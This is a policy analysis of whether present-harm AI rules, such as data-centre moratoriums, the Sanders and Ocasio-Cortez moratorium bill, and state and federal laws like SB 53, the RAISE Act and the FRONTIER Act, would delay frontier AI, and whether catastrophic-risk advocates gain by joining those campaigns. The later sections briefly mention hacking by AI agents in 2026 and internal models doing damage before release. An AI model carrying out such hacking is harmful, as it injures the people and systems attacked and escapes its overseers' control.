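Industry concentration doesn't explain these outcomes, though it does make regulation easier. Three companies dominated the American car industry, which survived, while supersonic aviation had just as few companies and collapsed.

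Whether a company could remove the harm and keep the product mattered more. Carmakers could clean up exhaust without making cars useless, but nobody in 1973 could build a supersonic airliner without a sonic boom, because the boom came from the speed that passengers were paying for.

It also mattered whether customers had alternatives. Airlines could fly ordinary jets and utilities could burn coal, so they had little reason to fight hard for the newer technology. Most American drivers, by contrast, had no good alternative to a car.

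### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

Most everyday harms from AI are more like engine exhaust than a sonic boom, because a developer can usually fix them without making its model less capable. Heavy electricity use is more like the boom, since a more capable model usually needs more computing. If a community objects to any large new use of electricity, the developer's only option is to build somewhere else.

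Demand for AI is also much stronger than it was for Concorde, and private investors are paying for most of the expansion. Congress could end the supersonic project by refusing to fund it, but it can't stop the next AI model that way. However, customers can keep using the previous model instead of a new one. If the next generation cost much more to develop and worked only slightly better, a rule that raised the cost further could matter as much as it might have for Concorde.

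No American agency has the power over AI training that the AEC had over reactors. Many different states and counties approve data centres, so one adverse ruling could not suspend most of the industry's plans. If a court or agency did gain such power, though, a halt would have a larger effect than the one in 1971. At the recent rate of growth in METR's time horizons, an eighteen-month halt to all progress would prevent about six doublings.

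AI developers also have some protection from the cost increases that hurt nuclear power. Eash-Gates and colleagues trace much of the increase to work at the building site, while most of a data centre's cost is for chips and other factory-made equipment. Builders finish a data centre in far less time than the decade that some reactors took, so officials have less time to change the rules during construction.

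Congress has also weakened the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that the Calvert Cliffs plaintiffs used. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a bill that gives opponents of a project less time to challenge it on environmental grounds, restricts who can sue and limits courts' ability to block construction, according to Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*. New data centres will need a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power supply, which the richest developers can afford. But the Act governs federal agencies, so weakening it does not stop a county from refusing to rezone land.

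## If the side effect is small, do catastrophic-risk aims lose by joining these campaigns?

Present-harm rules have delayed frontier AI very little so far, and even the widest state pauses on data centres would probably delay it by only three or four months. The small delay alone does not make these campaigns a bad choice for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Winning a fight over water use or chatbots could raise or lower the chance that legislators later pass laws on catastrophic risk, and this political effect may matter more than the delay.

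| | Laws on catastrophic risk become more likely | Laws on catastrophic risk become less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Long delay | Joining brings both time and better laws | Joining pays only if the time is worth more than the lost laws |
| Short delay | Joining pays if it costs little | Joining uses up money and goodwill and leaves the danger greater |

Suppose a good law on catastrophic risk would reduce the danger as much as a two-year delay. A campaign that delays frontier AI by three months is worth joining unless it lowers the chance of that law by more than 12.5 percentage points. For a campaign that delays it by ten days, the limit is 1.4 points. Nobody can measure a political effect that small, so the choice depends on political judgement. So far, there is little sign in state legislatures that narrower rules crowd out laws on frontier models, but some proposals in Congress are more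 worrying.

### Allies with other aims

Supporters of an alliance compare it to a fight over a coal power plant. Residents object because the builder lacks planning permission and the plant would spoil their view, while an environmental group wants to prevent carbon emissions. Moving the plant would satisfy the residents without reducing emissions. But new sites are hard to find, so a local victory might end the project, and the residents do most of the campaigning. Some of them may also come to share the group's concern about emissions.

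A candidate can campaign for both causes. Will Lawrence, a Democrat whom Michigan voters elected to Congress in November 2026, built his campaign on opposing local data-centre development and also called for a pause on AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The usual reply is that allies may settle for compensation, which would not make AI any safer. In *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*, Garofalo and Adelson defend moratoriums because states need time to decide whether to keep tax breaks, what data centres should pay for power and water, and how residents can take part in siting decisions. But they can also imagine data centres as a net benefit to a town if the owners pay for the harm they cause. If allies accepted those terms, the data centres could still open and developers could train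 the same models in them.

Congress seems to be heading for a settlement of this kind. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The act would require state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it, but the permitting law that Trump signed in December also requires new data centres to plan for their own electricity costs, and makes it harder for opponents to stop construction in court.

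Copyright owners have settled too. Many artists say they want the right to refuse, not just a fee, but in the Anthropic case the owners of fewer than 0.4% of the works opted out of the settlement.

The coal analogy therefore works best where replacement sites are scarce and the opponents won't take money, as in New Mexico, where the land commissioner blocked Project Jupiter's pipeline. It works poorly for lawsuits that end in a licence. Some people who welcome the lawsuits would still rather spend their own money campaigning for a global moratorium, because courts are slow. Others fear that lawsuits brought mainly to obstruct AI companies would alienate employees who share their worries.

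### The case against joining

Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that people should oppose a pause even if they care only about catastrophic risk. Leicht wrote it about a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to data-centre construction in March 2026.

He expects such a halt to pass only if people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies support it alongside those who fear extinction. Most of the other groups have more voters and lobbyists, so they would decide what to give up in negotiations. Congress might pass the halt without the ban on chip exports, or restrict the release of models but not their development inside the companies.

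Leicht thinks that a partial victory would be worse than none. If only the United States stopped, he argues, chips, money and researchers would eventually move to countries where voters have less influence over AI. He considers the present situation fortunate because democracies control most of the supply chain and progress depends on large, visible data centres. A treaty could prevent this move, but it would take far longer than a domestic ban, and politicians facing an election would pursue the ban first.

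He also doubts that a radical demand would make milder ones look reasonable. That can happen when moderates want a weaker version of the same thing, as with carbon emissions, but here, he writes, moderate Democrats rejected the whole idea within hours. One of them, Senator John Fetterman, wrote that he would not "help hand the lead in AI to China", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026).

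Events since then have gone partly against Leicht. In June Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a national moratorium (Siegel 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul's one-year pause in New York looks much like the milder version that Leicht thought nobody would offer. In July Senator Mark Warner, whom Leicht lists among the moderates who rejected the moratorium, proposed federal testing of AI models. His opposition evidently did not stop him from backing safety rules, though the moratorium may have had nothing to do with his proposal.

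Another opponent, who also fears an AI catastrophe, worries that the moratorium will tie AI safety to one political camp. Much of the public opposes data centres because of the water and electricity they use, so politicians may come to dismiss any limit on AI as left-wing environmentalism. On this view, the best outcome would be a bill that gets Washington talking about a pause and then fails.

This worry applies more to the federal bill than to the wider backlash. Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered the largest permit freeze of 2026, and Leicht himself notes that the Republican senator Josh Hawley sympathised with the sponsors' concerns. But in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), which reports on a November press conference for the bill, the only lawmakers named are Democrats and Sanders, an independent.

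Some of the criticism comes from the left. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls moratoriums a "massive strategic blunder for the Left". It argues that blocking buildings will not give the public control over how AI develops and will probably concentrate wealth further. Garofalo and Adelson would answer that a pause gives the public time to write the rules. That did not happen in Texas, where the environmental regulator resumed permitting almost four weeks before the grid operator's report was due. New York is still writing its rules.

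People who campaign against present harms have their own reason to be wary of an alliance. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety research to steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immature science of testing models was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge don't claim that such research is useless.

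### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act is the clearest attempt to address both catastrophic risk and present harms in one law. Its findings include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", along with warnings about jobs and surveillance. Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

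The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including work already under way. It would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. Most state and local moratoriums spare projects that already have permits, but this bill would stop those too.

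The halt would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws that did all of the following and expressly lifted it:

- require the federal government to approve AI products before release, checking among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity"
- prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it creates
- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and deny them subsidies
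- let affected communities reject a data centre
- require union jobs with strong labour standards at data centres

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban is meant to stop developers from moving abroad, but Leicht objects that it would do nothing about chips already overseas or supply chains that later shift away from the United States.

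The effect on computing would be far larger than that of any state pause. The earlier seven-month estimate for a year without new American data centres assumed that owners kept putting better chips into existing ones. The bill bans upgrades, and its definition of a data centre includes server racks, so it might stop these replacements too. If so, American computing power would hardly grow. By the same rule, a year's halt would delay progress by nearly a year, or by about seven months if algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless. Leading developers could shorten the delay for a while by outbidding other users for existing chips.

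The design is politically clever because it would give companies that wanted to build again a reason to support a safety law. But Congress could repeal the halt at any time, even if the conditions had not been met. A majority that wanted the data centres more than the safety law could accept payment for grid upgrades and drop the other conditions.

The campaign for the bill already leans that way. Sanders announced the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). But the letter that the environmental group Food & Water Watch asks its supporters to send discusses water, energy bills and climate, not extinction, approval of AI products or chip exports (Food & Water Watch, *Congress*). The group also hosted the November press conference, where Representative Chellie Pingree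 of Maine spoke about power prices, the grid, air and water. If Congress negotiates over the bill, the bill's best-organised supporters will probably defend those points hardest.

The bill has little chance for now. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March, and there is no public sign that either chamber has voted on it. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but many of them don't support the bill. Trump would almost certainly veto a halt, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted.

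For Sanders, at least, the narrower campaign over buildings did not replace the broader one over advanced AI. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Crowell & Moring reports. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

### What happened in the states

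California and New York have passed rules against present AI harms and have also regulated frontier models. The frontier rules would have been less likely if the present-harm rules had used up legislators' interest in AI.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the frontier-model law SB 53 in September 2025, two weeks before he signed the companion-chatbot law SB 243. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, in December 2025. She paused large data centres seven months later and signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots in November 2026 (WAMC, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, 2026). Illinois, which restricted AI therapy in 2025, has also considered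 a frontier-model bill, SB 315.

Both frontier laws are weaker than the bills the legislatures first passed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's original bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul's changes removed that ban and cut the maximum to $3 million. She agreed to these changes before she paused data centres, so the pause cannot have been the reason for them. Industry lobbying is a more likely reason.

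But California and New York regulate technology more than most states, so passing several AI laws may only show that their legislators favor AI regulation. Utah has regulated mental-health chatbots since 2025, but the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce it.

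Data-centre pauses also use up little legislative time when a governor imposes them by order, as Hochul and Abbott did. They may still use up political will, because a governor can satisfy worried voters with a mild measure and then avoid a stronger one. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, prefers Hochul's pause to the stricter moratorium that the legislature passed in June, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). As of late November she had neither signed nor vetoed the stricter bill, and she has until the end of the year to decide (WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026)). A veto would be some evidence that one AI measure can displace another, although both of these measures concern data-centre buildings.

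### What federal pre-emption would remove

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, threatens the frontier-model laws more directly. The alliance's best result so far also came in a fight over pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The moratorium would have endangered both child-safety rules and frontier-model laws, so supporters of each had reason to oppose it. California and New York completed their frontier laws within six months. Leicht accepts that the broad coalition worked in that fight, but thinks it is easier to block a bill together than to write one.

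Later proposals have tended to separate the allies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also requested a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare state rules on child safety and data-centre infrastructure. Such a law would give parents' groups and local residents little reason to oppose it, leaving supporters of frontier-model laws to oppose it alone.

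The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, originally followed the same pattern. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but not affected protections for minors or laws that apply to businesses generally. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

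States would have got a federal law in exchange. The bill requires independent audits and continuing safety assessments from developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. People who fear a catastrophe could gain from this trade, since a federal rule would cover every leading American developer. An earlier draft would have suspended state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia would leave child safety to the states and catastrophic risk to Congress, but still opposes a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

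Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. Her November outline would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Voters' anger about data centres may have helped Trahan. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and the Democrats whom that anger helped elect can now write a stronger safety bill. But the summer's hacking by AI agents probably also helped, and nobody can separate the two effects.

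### Would the extra time be useful?

The rules most likely to cause a delay would do so in 2028 or later, when data centres that don't yet have permits are due to open. A delay then could suit people who want new laws, because a safety law passed in 2027 would have time to take effect. But it would come too late for anyone who expects the decisive models before 2028.

Any delay caused by American building limits would also affect American developers more than others. If the leading American companies lost three months, Chinese developers and the makers of open models, which anyone can download, could partly catch up. People who trust the current leaders more than their rivals will see that as a drawback. A safety law with the same reach has the same drawback, but it can at least require the leaders to do safety work during the delay.

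A shortage of chips comes with no such requirement. OpenAI spent its 2026 training pauses isolating its systems and testing their defences because it had stopped over poor security. A developer waiting for a building permit has no particular reason to do safety work, and might cut safety experiments to save chips for the next model. Governments would not necessarily use the time either. New York's officials are spending their year on how data centres affect the environment, not on what AI models can do.

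Present-harm rules also have the least effect on models that companies use only internally. Age checks and injury suits apply to products. Data-centre limits reduce the chips available for everything, but a developer can protect its research by rationing customers' access first. Yet a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as the hacking of 2026 showed. Even the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would require approval only before a product's release, so a company could comply with that condition while using a more dangerous model to do its own research.

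Laws written for catastrophic risk can apply directly to models inside the laboratories. SB 53 makes large developers send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would go further and let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". For someone worried about those risks, that power would be worth more than a few months' delay, provided the secretary learned of the danger in time and was willing to act.
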